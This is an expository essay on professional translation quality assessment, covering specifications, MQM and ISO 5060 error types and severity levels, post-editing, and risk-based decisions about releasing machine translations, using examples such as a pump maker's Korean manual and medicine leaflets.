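# Professional translation quality assessment as a model for judging whether AI output is good enough to use

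## What translation quality assessment is

Translation quality assessment is the practice of judging whether a translation is good enough, and for what purposes. Many of the people who pay for translations cannot judge this themselves. For example, a Danish pump maker that sells to Korea may have a Korean maintenance manual, translated by an agency or a machine, that nobody in its office can read. The firm must still decide whether to ship the manual with the pumps. A mistake may only puzzle a mechanic briefly, but it may also do more serious harm. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) lists legal, financial, reputational and health-related harm among the possible consequences for readers, clients and translators. The translation industry has therefore developed procedures in which people who can read both languages assess a translation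 and report to people who cannot.

Scholars mostly write "assessment", while W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary from the web's standards body, prefers "evaluation" because the abbreviation TQA also stands for translation quality assurance. Quality assurance means auditing a supplier's processes, whereas evaluation, the subject here, means inspecting the product.

### Source texts, machines and editors

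The source text is the original against which an evaluator checks the translation, in this case the Danish manual. A person can translate it into Korean, a machine can translate it without anyone editing the result (raw machine translation), or a machine can translate it and a person can correct the output (post-editing).

The two main kinds of machine translation system are neural translation engines and large language models. A neural translation engine is a neural network that developers train only to translate, using large collections of texts paired with their translations. The European Commission trains its own engine, eTranslation, on material that EU translators have built up over 30 years. A large language model learns from text of all sorts and translates when a user asks it to. In July 2026 the Commission's translation department also released an open language model for EU topics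 and terminology in all 24 official languages, the trade news site Slator (2026) reported. A buyer can give a language model instructions about readers and tone along with the text, whereas an engine usually takes little besides the text.

Both kinds of system can still make mistakes. In a chapter of the handbook *Machine translation for everyone*, edited by Kenny (2022), Sharon O'Brien notes that one sentence may be accurate and the next contain a serious error in meaning or an omission. A reader who has only the translation may not notice the difference.

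Post-editing has two levels, light and full. The 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines light post-editing as work towards a "merely comprehensible" text and full post-editing as work towards a text comparable to a human translation. Under more concrete guidelines from 2010 by the Translation Automation User Society, an industry body, editors at both levels keep as much of the machine's wording as possible, check for accidental additions and omissions, and repair anything offensive. In full post-editing, they also correct grammar, punctuation and formatting and use the client's terminology.

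O'Brien doubts that light and full post-editing can be kept separate in practice. One of her examples is a machine-made sentence about teachers who "could be training" to bring languages into "early learn settings". Two quick changes make it flawless, so light effort produces the result expected of full post-editing. Another sentence, in which a report "reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum", needs rewriting before it makes sense. The effort depends on what the machine produced. She adds that translators dislike agreeing to produce merely comprehensible work and that buyers are reluctant to admit having ordered it. A pump maker that orders "light post-editing" therefore knows less than it might think about the text it will get back.

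Post-editing is a form of revision, which is an older activity. A reviser compares a finished translation with its source text. A reviewer, in the W3C glossary, reads only the translation, to check that it is right for its subject. If the Danish firm asked a Korean engineer for a review, she would probably spot a wrong name for a valve. She could easily miss that a safety warning was missing, since the text would read well without it.

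### From faithfulness to purpose

The reviser's criteria have changed over the past sixty years. Liu, Lo and colleagues trace the change through translation studies in *Evaluation Briefs*. Early theorists wanted equivalence, which required a translation to reproduce the meaning and structure of the original as closely as the languages allow. Juliane House then pointed out that a translation has to suit its readers as well as its original, and that the balance depends on the text. For example, a translator leaves the myths and customs in ancient Greek poetry unfamiliar, but adapts the jokes in an advertisement and hides the fact that it was translated. In 1978 Hans Vermeer went further with Skopos theory (from the Greek for "purpose"), under which a translation is judged by whether it does what it was commissioned to do.

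A translation's purpose must be written down before anyone can check the translation against it. Christiane Nord's translation brief does this by naming the readers, the time and place of reading, the medium and the reason for the text. By 2015 ISO had a list of 22 elements for such a brief, including language variant, style guide and reference materials. The translation industry usually calls the brief a specification, meaning the written agreement on a text's purpose, readers and requirements.

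Industry readily adopted this approach. Hiebl and Gromann (2023) surveyed 41 publications in *Quality in Human and Machine Translation* and found that the literature had moved from a single ideal of quality to different grades. Miguel Jiménez-Crespo, a scholar whose work they cover, says translation has become a "fit-for-purpose product" whose quality level the customer chooses according to budget, risk, audience and how long the text has to last. The introduction to ISO's *Translation services* (2024), the current international standard on evaluation, likewise treats a translation as a product that must meet requirements. Translator training has followed. In *Competence Framework*, the reference document for European master's programmes, Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues (2026) describe the graduate's work as producing fit-for-purpose texts, post-editing machine output and evaluating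 its quality.

The W3C defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications", so the same sentence may be right in one job and wrong in another. Liu and colleagues give the example of medical information, where healthcare workers expect the technical term, but using it in a public health announcement for everybody may be an error.

This is a considerable help to a buyer who cannot read the translation. The pump maker cannot judge the Korean, but it can write the standard because it knows who will open the manual, what they will be holding at the time, and which part names must match the labels on the machine. Writing a precise standard can still be difficult. House considers a text's purpose hard to determine exactly, and a customer who selects a quality level may not understand which errors it allows. If the specification is vague, the evaluator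 has to guess. Evaluators in machine translation research have often had to do this. Liu and colleagues observe that the field's big yearly competition sets tasks such as "news" or "general" translation without naming a reader, and they propose giving evaluators their own brief.

### Impressions and counts

An evaluator can judge a translation against its specification in two ways. In holistic evaluation, they form an overall impression of qualities such as readability and accuracy. In analytic evaluation, they find individual errors, label them and add them up.

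Machine translation researchers long relied on people's impressions of quality. They first asked people to rate output on five-point or seven-point scales, later to rank competing translations from best to worst, and then to score each one on a slider from 0 to 100. Liu and colleagues report that all these formats had problems with consistency, both between annotators and within the same annotator's work. They also object that recent versions of the slider ask for a single number to cover both meaning and grammar, which is bad questionnaire design. Buyers can't tell from that number whether a manual that scores 72 has clumsy phrasing throughout or elegant phrasing and one reversed instruction.

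An error count is easier to act on because each deduction points to a place in the text, so an editor can fix the error and a translator can dispute the deduction. The certification exam of the Canadian Translators, Terminologists and Interpreters Council, for instance, takes off ten points for a major translation error, such as a significant misinterpretation, and five for a minor language error.

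Counting errors also has drawbacks. Analytic methods often work through a text in sentences or phrases, so they can miss that a brochure fails to persuade even though every sentence is correct. Methods that look at the whole text catch this sort of failure better. Trained linguists also disagree about where an error begins, what type it is and how much it matters. In one intermediate design, Sonia Colina had raters choose the description that best fitted the text for each of several components of quality, then converted their choices into numbers. Her raters agreed rather well, though this may be partly because she had trained them beforehand.

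Using both approaches also lets assessors check one against the other. In a study that Hiebl and Gromann summarise, 12 students translated and post-edited two excerpts from wildlife documentaries, and six professional translators assessed the results with grades, an error count and questionnaires. The assessments showed no significant difference in quality between the translated and the post-edited texts. The sample is too small to show whether this holds generally, but because the study used several measures, the result is less likely to be due to a flaw in any one of them.

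### Scorecards, MQM and ISO 5060

Industry began doing analytic evaluation with scorecards, forms that list error types and the points deducted for each. For a long time companies invented their own, but carmakers were early to agree on a common one. A task force of the Society of Automotive Engineers (now SAE International) proposed the J2450 metric for service information, the text that mechanics work from. *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects* (Schütz, 1999) described how to apply the metric to machine translation, two years before the society formally issued it as *J2450_200112 Translation Quality Metric* (2001).

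J2450 works for any language and for human or machine output, but it deliberately does not measure style. Its scope statement therefore excludes owner's manuals and marketing, where style matters. The version that SAE stabilized in 2016, *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric*, keeps the same limit. The metric is a simple example of fitness for purpose, since a mechanic does not need good prose to repair a car.

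Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of the EU-funded QTLaunchpad project in 2014, provides a shared set of error types to avoid the confusion that a separate scorecard for every kind of text would cause. It began with a hierarchy of more than a hundred error types, from which each user picks the few that suit the job. Its designers intended it for both human and machine translation. Lommel and colleagues, several of whom maintain the framework, acknowledge that the first version's scores were hard to interpret and not comparable across kinds of content. The volunteer MQM Council, which has developed the framework since 2016, published a revised scoring model in April 2024.

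WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups enter their systems in competition, has used MQM in its official human evaluation since 2021. The method is laborious. For the 2023 competition, evaluators marked every segment in three independent rounds for English to German and Chinese to English, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). The competition's 2025 data include 14 language pairs evaluated in a lighter format, Error Span Annotation. Evaluators highlight errors and grade their severity without classifying them by type, then give the translation an overall score.

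However, the WMT competition ranks systems, and the pump maker needs to know whether one manual is good enough to use. The year's best system may still have put a wrong pressure value on page 40 of that manual.

ISO 5060, published in February 2024, is closer to the buyer's situation. It gives guidance on evaluating human translation, post-edited output and raw machine output under one scheme. Its clauses follow the order of the work, from the qualifications of evaluators through specifications, error types and their weights, severity levels, critical errors, sampling, the scorecard and the rating, to feedback and the settling of disputes. Disputes matter commercially because a failed translation usually means that somebody doesn't get paid.

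### How much translation machines now do

These procedures are now routinely applied to machine output. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects, up ten percentage points from the year before, and AI, mainly generative models, in 34%. Freelancers reported using machine translation in 54% of theirs. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that the same series of surveys put machine translation use at just over 30% in 2023. Trade associations, universities and the European Commission's language industry group run the survey together. The 2025 edition had 1,322 respondents, mostly freelancers, students and small European firms, and its organisers warn that the answers are opinions, not audited figures. In Britain, the trade association ATC (2026) found that nearly all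 language companies now use AI, though to widely varying extents.

Page counts have risen more steeply. eTranslation produced 890 million pages of raw machine translation in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017. No staff of revisers could read 890 million pages. By the European Commission's own figures, its translation department translated 2,499,000 pages in 2025, about one for every 356 from eTranslation. The two figures cover different sets of texts, because eTranslation also serves users outside the Commission, and many of its pages are presumably read only by someone who wanted the gist.

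Quality checking may not have kept pace with the use of machine translation. Only 16% of the language companies in the ELIS Research survey said they used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% a year earlier, though the 2025 sample contained more very small firms. Respondents of every kind complained that clients and agencies used machine translation indiscriminately to cut costs, even when the output was substandard.

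### The release decision

A firm uses these procedures in sequence to decide whether to release a text. The pump maker first sorts its texts by how serious a mistake would be, so the chapter on releasing pressure is handled differently from the list of spare parts. For texts that need checking, an evaluator checks a sample against the specification and marks each error by type and severity. The marks are converted into a score, which the firm compares with a limit it set beforehand.

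Someone also has to choose the judges. They may be professional translators, subject experts or software, and they do not all catch the same errors. If a post-editor corrects the text, the corrections are evidence of how well the machine translates, and the firm can use them when it sorts the next batch. The last step is to find out whether mechanics in Korea service the pump correctly when they use the translation. This step is the easiest to skip because the manual has already shipped by then.

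## Sorting texts by the cost of a mistake

Besides its manual, a firm like the Danish pump maker may need to translate a spare-parts list, emails from Korean customers and a slogan for a trade fair. For each text, it can use the raw machine translation, pay for light post-editing, pay for full post-editing, or have a translator translate it from scratch. It usually has to choose before there is a translation whose quality can be measured, but it knows who will read the text, what they will do with it and what could happen if it is wrong.

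### Harm and liability

Sorting texts in this way is a form of risk management. In 2015 Carmen Canfora and Angelika Ottmann applied ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any organisation, to translation. In 2019 *Risk management and post-editing competence*, by Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora, extended the approach to machine translation. Before the work starts, the client lists the harms a bad translation could cause to the translator, the agency, the reader or the client itself. These range from confusion and a damaged reputation to broken equipment, lawsuits, injury and death. The client then estimates how likely each harm is and decides which ones it can tolerate.

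The answers put each text in a risk class with its own procedure. Nitzke and colleagues suggest raw output or light post-editing for low-risk texts and full post-editing for high-risk ones. For very high-risk texts, the client should use machine translation only if full post-editing plus further checks, such as revision, would be safe enough. Even then, the machine, editor and reviser together may cost more than a translator who starts from scratch.

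A first sorting rests mostly on severity, because severity is easier to judge than likelihood. An engineer at the pump firm can say how a wrong pressure value would injure a mechanic's hands. But hardly anyone can say how often a given translation engine gets pressure values wrong in Korean before an evaluator has looked at its output, and at this stage no evaluator has.

Nitzke and colleagues warn that if a mistranslated instruction injures someone, a court could also hold the client partly to blame, on the grounds that using machine translation and post-editing for such a dangerous text was negligent. They knew of no such judgment in 2019. A firm that had recorded how and why it sorted its texts could at least show the court that record.

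Confidential text pasted into an open online translator can end up on the web, as happened to the Norwegian oil company Statoil. Such a leak can hurt a client more than a bad translation would.

Pym's *Risk Management in Translation* (2025) gives risk a larger role than Canfora and Ottmann, who use it to help a manager choose a procedure. Pym offers it as a way to understand what successful translation is, once scholars have given up fidelity and equivalence as the standard. In his account, the greater the cultural differences, the greater the risk that communication fails. If he is right, the pump maker may need a different route for each language. A Swedish mechanic probably shares most of the Danish writer's assumptions about workshops and safety signs, but a Korean mechanic may share fewer, so the same sentence could need more care in Korean.

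### The decision tree

Nitzke and colleagues arrange the choice as a tree of questions for the client or project manager to answer in order.

The first step in the tree is to decide whether machine translation is an option. Literature, marketing and slogans are usually unsuitable, because a good translation of them may have to depart a long way from the original, and machine output tends to follow it closely. As a rule of thumb, a text suits machine translation if it suits translation memory, which is software that stores past translations and suggests them for similar sentences. Texts that carry risks the organisation will not accept are also unsuitable. All unsuitable texts go to a human translator.

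Next, the client needs a suitable system. If its own engine doesn't produce good output for this kind of text, or it has no engine, it may have enough past translations to train or improve one. Otherwise, it can use an outside system, provided that this would not expose sensitive information. It could send a web page that will be public anyway, but not a personnel file. If none of these options is available, the text again goes to a translator.

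The next branch of the tree depends on the number of readers. A text for one reader or a handful needs light post-editing or none. For a large readership, the client has to say how good the text must be. Low requirements again lead to light post-editing or none, and very high requirements may lead back to a human translator. For the middle range, the client considers risk a second time, and riskier texts get more editing. The amount is then adjusted for deadlines and the number of available translators. It also depends on how long the text will be used, since a notice that the firm will replace next week may not justify much work.

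Finally, the client checks whether the source text uses a controlled language, a restricted form of a language with rules for clear and consistent writing. If it does, light post-editing may be enough where the client would otherwise have ordered full post-editing. The client then chooses a level and writes a brief for the post-editor.

This last branch was already doubtful when the tree appeared. The same article cites research by Shaimaa Marzouk and Silvia Hansen-Schirra, who found that controlled language improved the output of older kinds of system but made no difference to that of neural ones. A firm that uses a neural engine today shouldn't order less editing just because the source text is in controlled language.

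The branch on readership has a worse fault. A hospital discharge letter has one reader. If the letter gets past the first question, perhaps because hospital staff don't think of letters as dangerous, the tree leads straight to light post-editing or none, with no further question about risk. With more readers, more people could be harmed, but the number of readers doesn't affect how badly a mistake harms each one. A safer tree would include a question about severity on every branch.

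Nitzke and colleagues present the tree as a theoretical aid and say that individual cases may need other solutions. They call for empirical studies of the economics of post-editing. They did not test whether firms that use the tree sort their texts better than firms that go by instinct.

### Easy for the machine, dangerous for the reader

The tree's first question covers both whether a machine can handle the text and whether a mistake would be tolerable. Warnings tend to meet only the first condition. Technical writers keep warnings short, repetitive and explicit because a misreading could hurt someone, and Nitzke and colleagues point out that these features also make warnings look ideal for machine translation. If the pump maker sorted by ease alone, the sentences where a mistake would be most dangerous would be among the first to be published without a human check.

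They raise the point against a 2017 forecast by Gary Massey and Maureen Ehrensberger-Dow, who expected machines to translate more and more repetitive content, such as user documentation, while people continued to translate marketing. Massey and Ehrensberger-Dow themselves added that a person must decide in each case whether the risk of mistranslation is ethically acceptable.

This argument is based on how people write warnings, and the article includes no count of machine errors in them. But it holds even if those errors are rare. Suppose an engine gets 999 warnings out of 1,000 right, but the remaining one tells a mechanic to open a valve under pressure, and the engine also ruins half the slogans. The firm would be foolish to spend its whole editing budget on the slogans, even though they are the worse translations.

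Post-editing reduces the danger but does not remove it. Neural output is fluent, and Nitzke and colleagues note that its errors are harder to spot than the broken word order of earlier systems. A tired editor could miss a missing "not" in a warning that otherwise reads well. The pump maker would do better to grade each text separately for its difficulty and for the harm a mistake could cause, and to release unedited output only where both are low.

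### The European Commission's categories

The European Commission's translation department, DG Translation, sorts its texts by purpose. In 2015 its quality advisers drafted guidelines that tie quality requirements to types of document and their risks (Biel, *Quality in institutional EU translation*, 2017). A shorter version for outside contractors, *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (European Commission, 2017), has four categories.

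| Category | Examples | What the translation must do |
|---|---|---|
| A. Legal documents | Regulations, court submissions, tenders, contracts | Be reliable enough to act on in complete confidence; use terms consistently; in EU legal acts, begin and end sentences where the original does |
| B. Policy and administrative documents | White papers, impact assessments, reports | Give correct and complete facts, persuade, and read like an original |
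| C. Information for the public | Press releases, brochures, posters, web pages | Be correct, clear and attractive; sound natural; adapt headlines and slogans where necessary |
| D. Incoming documents | Legislation and letters from member states | Convey the content accurately and match the terms of earlier correspondence |

The quality expected of each category differs in kind as much as in level. Biel finds that the department expects the highest quality in category A, especially in legislation, where every language version has the same legal force. It wants the most natural wording in category C, and categories B and D fall in between. For example, a translator may break up a long sentence in a press release but not in a regulation.

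None of the four categories allows low quality. In *Evaluation of outsourced translations*, Strandvik (2017), a quality manager in the department, explains that it defines fitness for purpose as high quality suited to the intended use. The department rejects the software industry's sense of the term, which is closer to "good enough".

The four routes from raw output to human translation do not fit this scheme very well, because they differ only in how much human work they involve. Even full post-editing usually does not require perfect style. That standard would suit a letter from a ministry in category D, but a brochure in category C needs better style, even though a mistake in it would rarely injure anyone.

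Sorting by whole document is also too coarse. Strandvik observes that a mistranslation in the binding articles of a law is likely to make the text less usable, while the same mistranslation in the explanatory memorandum is less likely to. A wrong date on page 55 of a report may not matter, but a wrong date for when a law takes effect does. The pump maker could therefore sort its manual by chapter and pay for a second check only where the text deals with pressure, electricity or lifting.

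The 2017 sheets are no longer the department's current reference. The European Commission now lists a 2024 *Guide to documents* among its translation resources.

### Raw output at the Commission

The European Commission's policy on machine output depends on who is reading. The Commission said in October 2026 that staff and other eligible users can get raw translations from eTranslation, and that the department's own translators may use or ignore its output. Its *Translating for Europe* (2025) says the output is meant to convey the general idea of a document and to give human translators a starting point.

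The public also sees raw output. In *The Commission’s use of languages*, the European Commission explains that it can offer machine translation on its websites when no human translation is available. Its standard notice, *Use of machine translation on Europa*, tells readers that no person is involved in the process, that the result can give them a basic idea of the content and that the Commission accepts no liability for errors. It also asks them not to use eTranslation for EU legislation. Authentic versions of the laws already exist in all 24 languages, so a reader would gain nothing from a machine version and might rely on a sentence with no legal force.

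Under the 2017 sheets, a press release has to be fit for publication from the start. Slator reported, however, that the Commission had begun to post immediate machine translations of releases on subjects such as the environment, fisheries and transport, with a disclaimer at the top. Eric Mamer, then its chief spokesperson, promised that human translations would replace them as soon as they were ready. Some of the machine versions were in languages that the press service had not offered before, so the alternative for a Finnish journalist, for example, may have been no Finnish text.

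Nitzke and colleagues' tree has no branch for publishing a raw text now and replacing it later. The practice seems reasonable where readers know what they are reading, can find the original and are unlikely to come to harm in the meantime. A disclaimer alone protects the publisher from complaints but doesn't help readers see which sentences are wrong.

### A legal minimum in American health care

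In health care, US law settles part of the sorting decision. Section 92.201 of Title 45 of the federal regulations, published in the eCFR as *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allows health care organisations to use machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, says in a December 2025 explainer that the wider rule covers virtually all entities in the health care system.

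Any one of the conditions is enough to require review. Two concern the stakes and one concerns difficulty, so a warning in simple words still needs review even if a machine could translate it easily. The rule also protects "an individual", so a letter to one patient gets the same treatment as a leaflet for thousands.

However, the section does not specify whether the translator must compare the machine translation with the source text, and a translator who reads only the Spanish could miss an omission.

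A court case left the translation requirement in place. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that contains the requirement, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The rule's other provisions remain in force, according to the Federal Register (2026) and a June 1 press release from the health department (HHS, 2026). The government's online code still contained the requirement on July 20, 2026.

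The regulation makes no exception for urgent translations, but the department has apparently allowed one. According to a summary by Family Voices, an organisation for families of children with special health care needs, a letter from the department's civil rights office allows a provider that cannot get a timely review to use the machine translation while it looks for a translator.

### Four documents

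A medicine warning such as "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours" uses easy language, but a mistake could kill someone, so a cautious manufacturer would stop at the tree's first question and hire a translator. A manufacturer determined to use a machine would need full post-editing and a separate revision. It would save very little, because the warning will stay on the packet for years and the translator's fee per reader is almost nothing. An American hospital may start with machine output for the same warning on a patient's information sheet, but a qualified translator must then review it.

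A regulation gets further down the tree because legal formulas repeat, the Commission has eTranslation, and nothing confidential has to leave its systems. But the readership is large and the text must meet the highest quality standard, so the tree leads to a human translator working from scratch. The Commission is less strict. Its translators may use eTranslation as they see fit, and law-making accounts for 57% of what they handle. For a regulation, having a competent person take responsibility for every sentence probably matters more than the tree's sharp distinction between translating from scratch and post-editing.

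A help forum can publish an answer about resetting a router as raw machine translation. The post is already public, more arrive every hour, and nobody would pay to have them all edited. If the advice fails, the user can ask again. Nitzke and colleagues describe a cautious variation for customer service, in which staff read a raw machine translation of the customer's message and reply with instructions prepared beforehand in the customer's language. The customer never has to follow machine-translated instructions, and staff can still order a proper translation if they don't understand the problem.

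The slogan stops at the first question, like the medicine warning, but for the opposite reason. The warning is easy for a machine to translate but must not be wrong, whereas the slogan is hard to translate and a bad version is mostly embarrassing. The slogan still deserves care because of where people see it. Strandvik remarks that a spelling mistake is probably a non-issue in a 15-page text but could be fatal in big letters on a poster. The claim that machines stay too close to the original has weakened since 2019 because a marketing manager can now ask a language model for a dozen loose translations, though somebody who knows Korean readers still has to choose among them.

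### Reliance and stakes

The tree is meant for a client who has a document and time to think, but a nurse using a phone to translate for a frightened patient has neither. In such encounters, it helps to ask how much the people involved rely on the machine and how much is at stake if they misunderstand each other.

There is little to worry about when someone relies only slightly on the machine and a mistake would do little harm, for instance when a visitor who speaks decent English looks up one word. A patient who speaks no English and asks the way to the canteen relies on the machine completely, but a mistake would at worst delay a meal. Most of these exchanges would not happen without the machine, and they take no work from interpreters.

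When the stakes are high, relying less on the machine gives some protection. For example, a bilingual colleague can check the machine's translation of a diagnosis before the doctor shows it to the patient. A doctor who uses an app to check a human interpreter is in a weaker position, because if the two disagree, the doctor cannot tell which is right. The risk is greatest when the stakes are high and the machine is the only translator, as when a surgeon explains an operation through a phone app. This may be the best option available in an emergency, but hospitals should not plan to rely on it.

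Raw output is harder to justify for a text that rarely changes. A hospital uses the same consent form for years, with many patients, and each signature has legal value. The hospital has time to order a proper translation and can spread the cost over everyone who signs, so it has almost no excuse for using raw output. A leaflet raises a similar problem because its readers cannot ask what a sentence means, whereas in conversation a puzzled look may prompt the speaker to try again.

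The hospital also has to count the risk of not translating. When Nitzke and colleagues' decision tree rules out machine translation, it sends the text to a human translator, which assumes that one is available. At night, the alternative to the app may be gestures, a ten-year-old relative or no communication at all. If a patient is bleeding and the interpreter is an hour away, refusing to use the machine may be more dangerous than using it. Even then, staff can lower the risk by using short, plain sentences, pointing at pictures and asking for the patient's consent to use a machine. If the translation goes into the medical record, they should mark it as machine-translated and keep the patient's original words beside it.

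### Who sets the categories

In the tree, the client or project manager usually decides. ISO's *Translation projects* (2024), the current international guidance, is also mainly for people who request translations, and it covers risk assessment and workflows. The client knows the product and the readers but may know little about the mistakes machines make. Nitzke and colleagues therefore want post-editors to be able to advise clients about risks and explain the consequences of ignoring them. A client in a hurry can still overrule this advice, and mistakes rarely harm the firm that saved money on editing.

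People who expect to answer for mistakes may check high-risk texts more thoroughly than the official procedure requires. Under a Commission contract that ran from 2012 to 2016, outside translators had to deliver texts that were ready to use, and staff were supposed to check only a 10% sample of each. Strandvik reports that almost 95% of the translations earned one of the top two marks, but staff still checked two thirds of the outsourced pages beyond the sample. They did so partly because evaluators had marked too generously, and partly because language departments did not dare to rely on a spot check for draft laws and other high-risk texts. The translation department of the European Court of Justice revises every outsourced ruling in full, because a sample cannot guarantee that the rest of the ruling has the right legal effect.

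All that checking was expensive, and Strandvik treats it as a possible waste. If the pages were court rulings, though, I would say the staff had noticed that the official category for them was too low.

American health providers first judge for themselves when accuracy is essential. The civil rights office can review that decision afterwards, and must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient. This review is a useful check when the people who write and pay for a text also grade its risks. A pump maker could get some of the same benefit by asking a few Korean mechanics which pages they rely on.

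### When the stakes change

A text may need a new category when its use changes. The Commission's category D consists of incoming documents that it translates for internal use, but their content often feeds directly into legislative drafts. A phrase that was good enough to show an official what a ministry wanted may not be good enough for a law. The same problem arises when an employee machine-translates a supplier's note to get the gist and a colleague later pastes the result into a manual. The colleague needs to know that nobody has edited the translation, and the firm needs to sort the text again.

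The cost of a mistake can rise suddenly during a conversation. A receptionist may use an app to move an appointment and learn halfway through that the patient has stopped taking his heart medicine. A forum thread about a router may turn to a swollen battery that someone wants to press flat. Organisations can prepare by agreeing on subjects that require staff to stop using machine translation, such as medicines, symptoms, consent and legal rights, and by making sure staff know whom to call. But the receptionist relies on the same app to learn about the heart medicine, and if it mistranslates the patient's remark, she may never realise that she should stop using it.

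The American regulation has an emergency procedure that could be extended to machines. If there is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available, another adult may interpret temporarily. When the qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or supplement what the first person conveyed. A clinic that has relied on an app could similarly keep the original words and the machine's version, then have an interpreter go through both with the patient before anyone acts on them further.

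## Marking errors by type and severity

An evaluator labels each error in a text by type and severity. Knowing the type helps people fix the error or prevent similar ones. Severity is how much the error matters to the people who will use the text.

### Seven types of error

MQM and ISO 5060 share seven top-level error types because ISO's working group harmonised its list with MQM's, according to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*. The descriptions in this table follow *What is MQM*, documentation from the translation software company Smartling. The examples are invented and show the pump maker's Korean manual translated back into English.

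| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A term departs from the usage of the field or the client | The manual has "safety tap" where the label on the pump has "relief valve" |
| Accuracy | The translation does not match the content of the source text | "Close the valve" becomes "open the valve" |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling or punctuation is faulty | "The pumps is running" |
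| Style | The text is grammatical but breaks the style guide or has the wrong tone | A short instruction becomes a long, polite request |
| Locale conventions | Data appear in a format that local readers do not use | A service date has the day first, as in Denmark, instead of the year |
| Audience appropriateness | The content does not suit the readers, however well translated | Mechanics in Korea are told to ring a Danish emergency number |
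| Design and markup | The layout or formatting is faulty | A diagram covers the last line of a warning |

Lommel and colleagues point out that accuracy here means agreement with the source text, not with the facts. A faithful translation of a false statement therefore contains no accuracy error.

Audience appropriateness is a separate error type because a faithful translation can still be useless to its readers. A 2018 draft from W3C's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group, which called roughly this type "verity", gives the example of a British car manual in the United States. The manual describes a right-hand-drive car, so some parts are on the wrong side for an American mechanic, even if every sentence is correct.

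Terminology and accuracy errors are harder to tell apart. In the same draft, a terminology error is wording that would be reasonable in general language but is wrong in a particular field or company. Calling a relief valve a "safety tap" is a terminology error, while calling it a "hose" would be an accuracy error. The distinction helps people find the cause of errors. Smartling notes that a rise in terminology errors may mean the client's glossary is out of date, and a rise in style errors may point to gaps in the style guide.

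### Choosing a shorter list

MQM arranges error types in a hierarchy. Accuracy, for instance, includes mistranslation, which includes false friends (words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning) and machine hallucinations. The full set of error types is called MQM-Full, and MQM-Core is a selection of the most widely used ones. The W3C draft recommends checking the fewest types that meet the users' needs.

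The specification determines which error types to mark. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, assigns the choice to the project manager. If nobody wrote a specification, the manager has to reconstruct one from educated guesses about why the client ordered the translation.

The pump maker might check its service manual for errors in accuracy, terminology, locale conventions and design, but not style. For a trade fair brochure, it would want to check style and audience appropriateness. It can also give some error types more weight than others. Lommel and colleagues suggest weighting accuracy above style in legal texts, and giving style or audience appropriateness more weight in marketing.

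Ready-made short lists of error types need checking against the job. Smartling's simplified version has five categories and no separate one for terminology. That could be adequate for a blog, but the pump maker needs to know whether the names of parts match the labels on the machine. An error that fits no category may not be counted, so a text can score better just because the list is shorter.

Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) were concerned that existing error lists suited European languages, so in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* they adapted the typology to annotate Asian languages more accurately. Researchers also shorten the list for narrow purposes. For example, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines translated tests for language models, uses only a reduced set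 of accuracy and fluency or style errors.

### Four levels of severity

Lommel and colleagues define the four usual MQM levels by an error's effect on use:

- Neutral: a change that the evaluator merely prefers, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
- Minor: an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- Major: an error that seriously affects any of these or hinders proper use of the product, because it loses or changes significant meaning or appears in a highly visible or important place.
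- Critical: an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or poses a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Each severity level above neutral carries more penalty points than the one below, and in many systems a text fails if it has a single critical error. ISO 5060 has only the top three levels.

Older definitions relied more on meaning. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* quotes Sharon O'Brien's 2012 definitions, which classed errors as minor if they were noticeable but did not harm the meaning, and major if they did harm it. Only her definition of critical errors also covered the product's usability. A spelling mistake on a poster would be minor under her definitions, but in MQM it can be major because it is highly visible.

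Companies can also define the same label differently. Smartling counts wording that sounds unnatural or departs from the style guide as major, even though some of it would have little effect on a mechanic. A buyer who receives a report of "six major errors" should ask what counts as major before rejecting the translation.

### One mistranslation, two levels

*Preliminary Stage* notes that the same error can be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another. Suppose a machine translates "for up to three days" as "for at least three days" in a leaflet for a strong painkiller. An evaluator should mark this error as critical because it turns a maximum into a minimum, and taking the drug for longer could injure the patient.

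Now suppose someone on a camping forum writes that a lamp runs "for up to three days" on one charge, and the machine makes the same mistake. A reader may be annoyed when the lamp goes out on the second night. The wording and the change in meaning are the same as before, but this error is minor.

If the post were about the painkiller, the error would be critical again, so the evaluator has to know who will act on the sentence and how.

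### A marked leaflet

Here is an invented passage from a leaflet for a cough syrup:

> Take 5 ml of the syrup every evening. Do not take the syrup with other medicines that make you sleepy. Keep the syrup away from children. See a doctor if the cough lasts longer than a week.

A machine translates it. Put back into English, the result is:

> Take 5 teaspoons of the syrup every evening. Take the syrup with other medicines that make you sleepy. Keep the mixture away from children. Go to see a doctor in the event that the cough has a duration of longer than a week.

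The specification says that adult patients will use the leaflet at home, without help. An evaluator could mark the passage as follows.

| Error | Type | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 teaspoons" for "5 ml" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Critical | A teaspoon holds about 5 ml, so the patient would take five times the dose |
| "Take" for "Do not take" | Accuracy (omission) | Critical | The leaflet now recommends a combination that the original forbids |
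| "mixture" for "syrup" | Terminology (inconsistent term) | Minor | There is only one liquid in the box, so most patients will understand |
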